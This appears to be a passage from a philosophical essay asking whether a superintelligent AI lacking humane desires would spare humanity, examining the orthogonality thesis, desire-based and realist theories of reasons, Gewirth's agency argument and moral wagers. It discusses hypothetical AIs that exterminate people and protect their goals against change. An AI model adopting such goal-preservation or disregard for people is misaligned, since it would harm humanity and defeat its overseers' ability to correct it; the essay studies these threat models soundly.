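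Other versions appeal to what someone *would* desire if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. If she is human, our survival very probably has value. But if a thing has value only when every possible intelligent being would desire it, a single clear-thinking paperclip maximiser is enough to deprive our survival of value. The online essay *Response to nostalgebraist* rejects a similar definition of "good" because nothing in the universe would satisfy it. It instead uses the word for a cluster of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and the end of suffering.

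None of these theories predicts that the AI will care about humanity. If value consists in what people desire, a superintelligence would know a great deal about value, because it would know what people desire. But it could know this without wanting those desires to be satisfied, and could even use the knowledge to harm people.

Alonzo Fyfe, who has developed his ideas largely online, calls his theory of morality desirism. He judges desires by whether they tend to fulfil or thwart other desires, and he thinks praise, blame, reward and punishment are tools for strengthening good desires and weakening bad ones. By this test, a desire that would lead an AI to exterminate humanity is about as bad as a desire could be, because it would thwart nearly everything anyone wants. People therefore have very strong reason to keep AIs from acquiring it.

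Desirism implies that a paperclip maximiser has a reason to make *us* care more about paperclips, but not that it has a reason to reform itself. Condemnation works only on desires that respond to it. People dislike blame and often grow to dislike whatever brings it on them, but a finished superintelligence might notice our disapproval without changing its desires. Training resembles reward and punishment more than condemning a finished AI does, so a desirist should want AI developers to do their moral persuading at that stage.

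### Titanium cubes and correct nests

None of the theories so far shows that a superintelligence with no humane desires could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this possibility in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine someone who desperately needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She can work out how to make them efficiently, and realising that cubes are boring won't make her stop. Whatever allows her to make these calculations could directly control action in another mind. That mind would do whatever led to the most cubes, without wanting money or having a family to feed.

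Yudkowsky and Soares think that such a mind could still get top marks in a written ethics exam. They illustrate the difference between knowing and caring with a parable about birdlike aliens who evolved to feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, so thirteen is correct and nine is not. One bird worries that their nests must be arbitrary if aliens elsewhere don't care about this. Another answers that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question birds naturally ask. Aliens who ignore the stones either never ask that question or work out the answer and don't care about it, so they don't disagree with the birds about what is correct.

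The boy-bird then suggests that aliens rich enough to travel between the stars could put the right number of stones in their nests, since this would take almost none of their resources. People often have a similar hope about AI, because Earth is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could use. The girl-bird replies that correct nests wouldn't be a priority for the aliens at all, not even a low one. A commenter on *Response to nostalgebraist* thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that an AI takeover would kill everyone, partly because the AI might be at least slightly kind. This view is compatible with the girl-bird's reply, because an AI with no humane desire would need some other reason to give up even a small share of its resources.

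The parable shows how a moral claim could be true and still leave a powerful mind unmoved. It doesn't show that morality is like the birds' feelings about nests. A realist will say that those feelings are a matter of taste, whereas the wrongness of killing gives everyone a reason not to kill, so anyone who ignores it is making a mistake.

The argument about cubes is better evidence, because it relies on the fact that people can plan things they have no desire to do. Crime novelists plan murders that they would never commit, and a murderer could follow the same plans. A realist can still object that planning on a superhuman scale would require so much understanding that moral beliefs, and new motives, would come with it. The example of the cube seller can't settle this, because she has ordinary human abilities and motives.

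Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe there is some goal that no agent could pursue efficiently. It follows that a society with huge resources and a million years could never design an agent that did, even under threat of destruction, and that no pattern of rewards or evolutionary pressure could produce one. It would also follow that a rich and highly motivated human society could not pursue the goal effectively. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature.

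Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid, for example, would not stay intelligent for long, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also chooses not to discuss moral realism, which is where a determined opponent would disagree with him. If understanding morality necessarily changed what an agent wanted, a society could no more build a wise paperclip maximiser than a square circle, however much money and time it had. Armstrong has shown that denying the thesis requires a very strong claim, which should make us cautious about denying it, but he has not shown that the claim is false.

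Bostrom thinks the Humean theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis could be true without it, although people sometimes suppose otherwise. Refuting the Humean theory would not be enough to make superintelligence safe because, as in the argument in five premises, a motive that came from moral belief might be too weak, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire the belief. Bostrom adds that engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to a belief or a desire. Such a system could still steer the world towards paperclips, and theories about how beliefs motivate human beings might not apply to it.

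### Indifference to Tuesdays and to agony

Derek Parfit thought Hume had left out some ways for a desire to be irrational. One example is the man, mentioned earlier, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He has no false beliefs about how much it will hurt, and he plans very well. His indifference therefore passes Hume's test, even though it seems irrational.

Street wrote a paper defending the man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which argues for a different reading of the example, she begins by asking how we should imagine him. If his preferences change at midnight, then when he books an agonising operation on Monday for the next day, he has to prevent his Tuesday self from cancelling it. He does seem to have a problem, but a desire-based account can easily criticise it as a conflict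 between his own aims at different times. Street claims more broadly that anyone who managed to hold such a preference with complete coherence would be eccentric but not mistaken.

Even if Parfit is right about the man, his conclusion doesn't easily extend to a paperclip maximiser. The man already cares about his own pain, with one pointless exception, whereas the maximiser never cares about human pain. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog tries to bridge this gap by starting with the AI's own well-being. He observes that no smart people are indifferent to their own suffering. He thinks a rational AI would first learn that its own happiness was good and then, following another of Parfit's arguments, see that the line between itself and others was arbitrary. But people were averse to pain before they did any philosophy. An AI that couldn't suffer, or had never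 cared whether it did, would have no such aversion to generalise from.

Parfit offered a more direct argument in *On What Matters* (2011). Sobel notes in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that this is the only one of his arguments against desire-based accounts that Parfit called "decisive". As T. R. Edward sets it out, the argument starts with someone who doesn't care about agony in his future. He still has a reason to avoid it, but he would have no such reason if people had reason only to satisfy their present desires. Therefore reasons don't all depend on present desires.

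Sobel accepts that we have reasons to avoid future agony. A desire-based account could accommodate these reasons by counting future desires as well as present ones. Parfit himself observes in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* that pain, in the sense that matters, is unwanted while one is feeling it. So a person who will be in agony tomorrow will then strongly want it to stop, and the account can treat that future desire as giving them a reason today. This seems a good repair, though it sacrifices some of the simplicity that made the theory attractive.

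Street goes further, holding that someone who coherently and knowingly doesn't care about a future pain has no reason to avoid it, because reasons can come only from his own outlook. Many people would sooner give up a theory of reasons than believe this, and Parfit seems more convincing on this point. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) now thinks his earlier account of how we can criticise someone's basic desires was wrong. Like many Kantians, he looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent.

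If Parfit's argument succeeds, some reasons don't depend on what the person who has them wants. And if our own agony provides such reasons, it is plausible that other people's does too. But the man in Parfit's example has a strong reason to avoid agony and is not moved by it. He will book the operation even if we call him irrational. If a paperclip maximiser had a strong reason not to kill us but was likewise unmoved by it, it would still kill us.

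### Condemning genocide without moral realism

Critics sometimes charge that if reasons and values depend on desires, nobody can really condemn genocide. The blogger nostalgebraist made a version of this charge against people who fear AI. *Response to nostalgebraist* quotes a long passage in which he compares them to a soldier who knows he would have fought for the enemy if he had been born in the other country. The soldier still kills for his own country, and has no argument to offer the people he shoots.

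The response accepts most of this description. Its author agrees that someone born a sadistic sociopath would value suffering, but wasn't born one and sees no reason to stop opposing suffering. It would be odd to want to give up what one cares about most because one might have cared about other things. This position is coherent. A woman who hates genocide can condemn it wherever it happens, even in an imagined world where her upbringing taught her to approve of it, because she judges that world by the values she has now.

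She can also condemn it from the victims' point of view, since it destroys nearly everything they want. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams says we can sensibly call someone cruel, selfish or inconsiderate even if he has no reason to change, so she can still use those words. She must give up only the further charge that he is irrational. That matters less than it might seem, because people seldom condemn those who commit genocide chiefly for reasoning poorly.

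In practice, she can often bring that charge against human perpetrators as well. Nazi officials believed many falsehoods about Jews, and most of them loved their families and cared about other people's suffering in some circumstances. Hume would say that their hatred rested partly on false beliefs, and Williams could find motives in them that better deliberation might start from. A paperclip maximiser could lack both the false beliefs and the better motives.

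A realist will still object that if she and a coherent killer disagree, one of them is *wrong*, and not merely that they have different aims. Street must deny that either is wrong from any standpoint outside both sets of values. This is a real drawback of Street's view, and someone who finds it intolerable has a good reason to be a realist.

Accepting or rejecting this implication makes no difference to what the AI will do. *Response to nostalgebraist* describes, from memory, a report that urging sociopaths to be kind because it is right mainly taught them to manipulate kind people better. Appeals to their interest in staying out of prison apparently did more. A superintelligence that heard our condemnation might similarly learn something about our psychology without changing its plans.

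### The three positions compared

The table shows what the desire-based accounts, and realism combined with each view of motivation, imply about a superintelligence that has no humane desires and could kill everyone. It assumes that realists are right that exterminating people is wrong, and "internalists" here means only those who think that every sincere moral judgement brings some motivation. The positions differ sharply on what the AI has reason to do, but they imply that its makers must do much the same things.

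| | Externalist realism | Internalist realism | Desire-based views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI have a reason to spare us? | Yes, whatever it wants | Yes, whatever it wants | For Williams and Street, only if sparing us serves something it already cares about. For Schroeder, perhaps in any case |
| Is it making a mistake if it kills us? | Yes, a moral mistake, and on some versions an irrational one | Yes. Either it never sincerely judged the killing wrong, or it did and a stronger motive won | For Williams and Street, not if its beliefs are true and its plans work, though we can still condemn it. For Schroeder, perhaps |
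| What would restrain it? | A desire to do what is right, or concern for people | A sincere moral judgement, if the motive that comes with it is strong enough | A desire that people live, or a goal that needs them alive |
| What must its makers do? | Give it that desire or concern, because knowledge of ethics won't supply either | Make sure that it judges sincerely and that its other motives can't prevail | Shape its desires while they still can, because argument will have nothing to work on later |

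## Arguments from rational agency, coherent goals and moral uncertainty

Some philosophers think that anyone who pursues any goal is committed to respecting other agents. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser that killed everyone would be contradicting itself, even if it had no humane desires and its moral judgements did not motivate it. Other writers hope that an AI would come to respect people by working out what its own goal means, or would spare them because it could not rule out that killing them was wrong.

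### Valuing oneself and valuing others

Christine Korsgaard's version of the argument from agency, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the human ability to reflect. A woman who feels an urge to do something can ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Her answer will depend on how she thinks of herself, for example as a mother, a doctor or a citizen. She can also ask why it matters whether she lives up to these roles. Korsgaard answers that human beings need reasons to act, and need some such conception of themselves to have reasons. So anyone who acts must consider herself important as a creature with this need. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's own humanity, in the Kantian sense of rational nature.

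Korsgaard admits that consistency does not then require the woman to value everyone else's humanity too. It may force her to accept that a stranger's desires give the stranger reasons, but not that they give her any. Korsgaard replies that reasons were never private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there could not be a language that was impossible in principle to share, because there would be no difference between using its words correctly and merely seeming to. She thinks reasons must be shareable in the same way. If someone calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise. You stop, or you feel that you should call back that you are late, which suggests that the other person has already given you a reason.

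*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* notes that philosophers have repeatedly criticised this step, then tries to reach a similar conclusion from Adam Smith's theory of moral sentiments. The example of the street shows how people behave when they already take each other seriously, but someone can understand a demand without treating it as a reason. An officer who intercepts the enemy's orders knows what they require and feels no pressure to obey them. A superintelligence might likewise understand our pleas without treating them as reasons.

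An AI might not even value itself in the way the argument requires. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard explains that to value people is to treat what they choose or care about as worth pursuing. Each of us values herself in this way, since she pursues her interests simply because they are hers. A paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips, not the satisfaction of its own interest in them, and it would melt itself down if that produced one more paperclip. Korsgaard could answer that such a machine doesn't really choose, because it never reflects on whether its goal gives it a reason to act. She thinks non-human animals act in this unreflective way. That answer may well be right, but then her argument does not apply to the machine.

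Reflection of this kind might not come with intelligence. John Rawls thought that the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good were sufficient for being a person in the political sense. In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could have both capacities without being able to feel anything, but they doubt that the two will emerge spontaneously in future models. Developers would most likely have to build them in deliberately.

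### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to get from agency to morality by logic alone in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises his argument. Spelled out for a paperclip maximiser, it runs:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose, such as making paperclips.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to act for it.
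3. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully for any purpose whatever.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, meaning that others ought not to take them from me.
6. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right, and that I must not destroy their freedom and well-being.

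Killing people destroys their freedom and well-being, so the AI may not do it. Gewirth claims only that any agent who denies these rights contradicts itself, not that he has found rights in the world. If the argument worked, it would avoid the problem of how a machine could detect moral facts, because the AI would need only logic and a purpose. The AI might try to avoid the conclusion at step 6 by claiming that it has its right because it is superintelligent. Gewirth can answer that it would need freedom and well-being just as much if it were less intelligent, so it would still have to claim a right to them.

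In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) proposes using this argument to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act for purposes at least as well as people can. He estimates that protection from extinction would require no more than one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he thinks no physical lock could be reliable enough. But a theorem limits every possible mind. No AI, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai hopes that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle would bind AIs to it in the same way. He wants a rule strong enough to prevent our extinction, not a complete ethics.

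The comparison with geometry fails at an important point. An AI can't square the circle because no such construction exists, but it can kill people whatever anyone has proved about their rights. The proof would show at most that it could not do so without contradicting itself. Kornai remarks that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild and that people live with it all the time. He therefore hopes for a further theorem showing that any system of reasoning able to prove more than a system containing Gewirth's principle must also prove the principle. AIs that accepted the principle would then have an advantage and could restrain the rest. He calls this speculative. Even if the theorem is true, an AI could use the better system for engineering and ignore what it proved about rights.

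### What the computer verified

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller carried out part of Kornai's programme. They wrote the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean. The checker confirmed that the conclusion follows from their premises, and a companion program found a small model in which all the premises are true, so they don't contradict one another. Their original proof shows that each agent must claim the right for itself, and a stronger version from April 2019 shows that each agent must accept that all agents have it.

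The software could not check whether the premises are true. In their comments on the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller identify three that they had to add to make the argument work. Roughly stated, they are:

- Whatever is an agent is essentially an agent.
- If something is possible, and is good by definition from an agent's point of view, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.

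The premise about essences implies that anyone who counts as an agent from her own point of view also counts as one from everyone else's. Kornai had worried that an AI might see us much as people see goldfish, and would not recognise us as agents at all. The formal proof doesn't resolve this worry, because its premises already exclude that possibility.

The premise that leads from "good" to "ought" matters even more. Under this premise, whatever is necessarily good for a particular person ought to happen, and this "ought" is not relative to anyone. A paperclip maximiser can agree that every person must regard her own life as good but still deny that her life therefore ought to continue. It then rejects a premise without contradicting anything it had already accepted. The formalisation is valuable mainly because it shows exactly where an AI unmoved by the argument would disagree.

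### From needing something to having a right to it

Critics of Gewirth had long doubted this step. Two chess players each need to keep their king safe to win. Each wants the other not to attack it, and each knows that the other wants the same. But neither has to claim that an attack would wrong her, and neither has any reason to spare the other's king. A defender of Gewirth can say that the players chose to play and could stop, whereas everybody needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. This makes the need more serious, but it doesn't turn the need into a claim on anyone else. The AI can try to stop people from interfering with it without thinking that interference would wrong it.

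Even Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book setting out Gewirth's argument in detail, reports in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that philosophers have been widely sceptical of Gewirth's claim.

David Enoch raises a more general doubt in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature of agency is supposed to produce moral requirements. If we tell the shmagent that he isn't really acting, he replies that we can call his movements whatever we like and that he is perfectly happy as he is. Similarly, the rules of chess apply to people who are playing chess, but they don't give anyone a reason to play chess instead of a similar game with different rules.

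A common reply is that nobody can opt out of agency, since anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that an agent would defeat itself by trying to become a shmagent, but thinks there could be shmagents who consider from the outside whether to become agents. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, answers the objection differently, arguing that agency can give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right in principle, since doctors have duties to their patients even though nobody has a duty to become a doctor. But a paperclip maximiser might have been a shmagent since its makers switched it on, and it doesn't need to win the argument or even take part in it.

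Arguments from agency also leave some people unprotected. Gewirth's principle protects "prospective" purposive agents, which covers a sleeping adult and perhaps a healthy baby, but probably not a baby with a fatal brain disease or someone in the last stages of dementia. An AI might protect them for the sake of relatives who love them, but not everyone has such relatives. Korsgaard goes further than Kant and argues that we must value all sentient beings as ends in themselves. If she is right, infants have the same kind of protection as everyone else. She acknowledges that this view has further puzzled readers who think rational choice is what we value in ourselves.

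### What counts as a paperclip

The philosopher Steve Petersen starts from the AI's goal instead of its agency. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he points out that "make as many paperclips as possible" is an imprecise instruction. It might cover staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips too flimsy to use or clips in a computer simulation. If an object counts as a paperclip only when someone has a chance of using it to hold paper, the AI will have to keep some paper and some people. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that the AI must learn what its final goal is.

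Petersen proposes that an AI could learn its final goal by testing it for coherence, or how well an agent's beliefs, goals and plans fit together. He is responding to a dilemma. If the AI tests its goal against some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has no standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen's answer is that coherence is a standard too formal to count as a goal. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want from life. He doesn't claim that coherence alone makes an agent ethical, and he takes seriously the example of a coherent Caligula, which Gibbard raised as an objection to Korsgaard.

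Petersen instead relies on what a coherent AI would believe about itself. The AI has to plan together with its future selves, but software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant with the same goals. The project is what continues, and Bostrom calls it a "teleological thread". Petersen argues that the thread also extends back to the designers, so an AI built to make paperclips will ask what they wanted the paperclips for. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, and the AI will find no clear place to stop. It will end up trying to make everyone's goals fit together, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. On his argument, even an AI that a mad scientist built to take revenge on a former boss would reason beyond the scientist's intentions.

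The step from the AI's goal back to its designers' intentions is hard to accept. Natural selection gave people many of their desires because those desires led to reproduction, but people who learn this don't conclude that they should have as many children as possible. If a woman's parents taught her the piano so that she could entertain their guests, and she prefers to play alone, she hasn't misunderstood her love of music. An AI could likewise regard its designers as the cause of its goal without treating their intentions as a guide to what the goal means.

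An AI's doubt about what counts as a paperclip also need not protect people. The AI could make only standard steel clips, which count on any reasonable definition, without deciding whether staples count. If clips had to be usable, it could build a few machines to file documents with them. Petersen accepts that his argument would not apply to an AI if its makers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a clip exactly and nothing else was needed to produce a superintelligence. He gives superintelligences about a 30 per cent chance of being ethical automatically.

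### Whether an AI would protect its goal

A paperclip maximiser might refuse to let any reflection change its goal. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, and so has an instrumental reason to keep them. Häggström relied on much the same idea in his reply to Müller and Cannon.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, when she has no cake to refuse, she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because she no longer has the goal when she declines the cake.

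A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. She will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it, and she decides not to press it. The critic concludes that she is irrational when she decides, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. This seems correct if she cares what happens to the wall, and not just about succeeding at whatever she is trying to do at the time.

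Another commenter puts a similar distinction in symbols. Let *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) be the value that an agent's goals at time *t* give to a state of the world *s*. One kind of agent maximises the expected total of *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>) over all future times, so it judges the whole future by its present goals and tries to protect them. Another kind maximises the expected total of *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>), so it judges each moment by the goals it will have then. The second kind would willingly give up the goal of making paperclips, but it would switch to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy, which is more likely to be counting to ten than acting ethically.

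If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an AI can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. They don't predict that it will, and an AI that stopped pursuing paperclips could adopt any other goal.

### A goal that refers to something undiscovered

An AI's attachment to its goal would help us if the goal referred to something the AI still had to discover. Suppose its makers give it the final goal "do what is good" without listing what is good. If it then learns that killing people is wrong, it will refrain from killing them, and its goal will stay the same. Similarly, a tourist who wants to see the oldest church in the country changes his route, but not his aim, when he learns that it is in a different town. Because the AI is attached to its goal, it would also resist attempts to make it indifferent to ethics. However, it would favour people only if that were morally right, so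 the goal isn't in itself a humane desire.

Petersen describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey, which Bostrom took up, for building an AI of roughly this kind. The AI considers many possible ways of scoring outcomes and gives each a probability of being the right one. It then chooses the act with the best average score. Suppose that it is 80 per cent confident in a view on which replacing humanity with happier minds scores +10, and gives 20 per cent to a view on which this is a terrible wrong and scores −100. The average is

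0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12,

so it leaves people alone, although it thinks that replacing them would probably be right. If the wrong scored only −30, the average would be +2 and the AI would go ahead.

Petersen says it is a mystery how engineers could specify the test the AI would use to decide which scoring is right. There are also moral difficulties. If moral facts are like the instructions in Carlsmith's sealed envelope, the AI will devote itself to finding out something it can never know. If there are no moral facts, its goal refers to nothing, and its behaviour is hard to predict. And if the moral truth favours replacing humanity, the more closely the AI follows it, as its makers intended, the more dangerous it will be.

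### The wager

An AI with a fixed goal might still hesitate to kill people if it thought there was some chance that killing them was objectively wrong. The reasoning is that sparing us avoids a terrible wrong if moral realism is true, and loses nothing that matters if it is false, because then nothing matters. According to Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Yudkowsky held a version of this wager about superintelligence in 1997, but now rejects the argument for restraint.

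For an AI that also wants paperclips, we can write the score of sparing people as

*p* × *w* × *V* − *G*.

Here *p* is the probability the AI assigns to extermination being objectively wrong, and *V* is how bad extermination would be if it were wrong, which we can measure as 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> wrongful deaths. The weight *w* is the number of paperclips the AI would give up to avoid one death it knew to be wrongful. *G* is the number of paperclips the AI forgoes by sparing people. The AI spares people if the score is above zero.

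*G* depends on how the AI spares humans. If it leaves the Earth alone, it forgoes about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> one-gram paperclips. If it instead moved everyone into artificial habitats that used 1,000 tonnes of iron per person, it would forgo only 8 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

| What the AI considers | *p* | *w* | *p* × *w* × *V* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth alone | 0.01 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | It takes the iron |
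| Leaving the Earth alone | 0.01 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | It spares people |
| Moving people to habitats | 0.01 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | It spares people |
| Moving people to habitats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | It kills them |

A modest concern for morality could therefore save lives if the AI could act on it using few resources, even if the AI thought that morality was probably an illusion. But if the AI gave morality no weight (*w* = 0), raising *p* or *V* wouldn't help, and it would kill everyone even if it were certain that this was wrong. An AI that already cares about doing right can use the wager to decide how to act when it is in doubt, but the wager doesn't give any AI a reason to start caring. So *w* has to come from somewhere else, such as the AI's training or a motive that accompanies moral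 belief.

The wager can also backfire on an AI that does care. In expectation, a 1 per cent chance that killing 8 billion people is wrong equals 80 million wrongful deaths. Suppose the AI also gives a one-in-a-million chance to a view like that of Metzinger's machine, on which each of Sagan's 500 trillion future lives would be as bad as a wrongful death. That equals 500 million wrongful deaths on the other side, so by the same reasoning the AI should exterminate us. It could restore the balance by giving some probability to the view that those future lives would be good, but then it might prefer to fill the future with happier beings than us. Reducing Suffering makes the related objection that one can construct such wagers for any number of absurd ideas, such as praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle".

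In *Against the Normative Realist's Wager*, Carlsmith criticises the wager as a guide to how people should act. He imagines that an angel called Martha, who knows whether there are moral facts over and above the natural world, offers you a deal. If there are such facts, she will give you 100 dollars; if not, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. By the wager's reasoning, someone who puts the chance of such facts at 1 per cent, and thinks that nothing matters without them, should accept. The deal is worth a dollar on average, and the burning would happen only if nothing mattered. Carlsmith thinks it is obviously a terrible deal.

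One reason to refuse is that things might matter even if the natural world is all there is. Carlsmith considers someone who assigns a probability of 1 per cent to this possibility, 10 per cent to non-natural moral facts and 89 per cent to nothing mattering. One button saves one life if there are non-natural moral facts, and another saves ten lives if there are none. By her reckoning the buttons are equally good, since 0.10 × 1 = 0.01 × 10, even though the first has a 10 per cent chance of saving one person and the second has a 90 per cent chance of saving ten.

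Carlsmith also thinks that most people would go on caring even if nothing mattered. Nihilism is the view that there are no facts about what anyone should do, not that everyone should be indifferent. He imagines a tribe that used to protect its temples for the sake of a god who lived in them. When its members lost their faith, they found they loved the temples anyway. Their neighbours, who still believe, would let a sorcerer burn all the unbelievers' temples in return for a few extra bricks on their own temples, because no god would suffer. The unbelievers object that nobody asked them whether the god's interests should decide the matter.

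A paperclip maximiser could object in the same way. Its desire for paperclips never depended on whether they mattered, so if it gave them up in a world without moral facts, it would still lose 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> things that it wants. The wager assumes that it would lose nothing, because paperclips would not matter in such a world. But the maximiser would no more give up paperclips for that reason than a parent who became a nihilist would give up a child.
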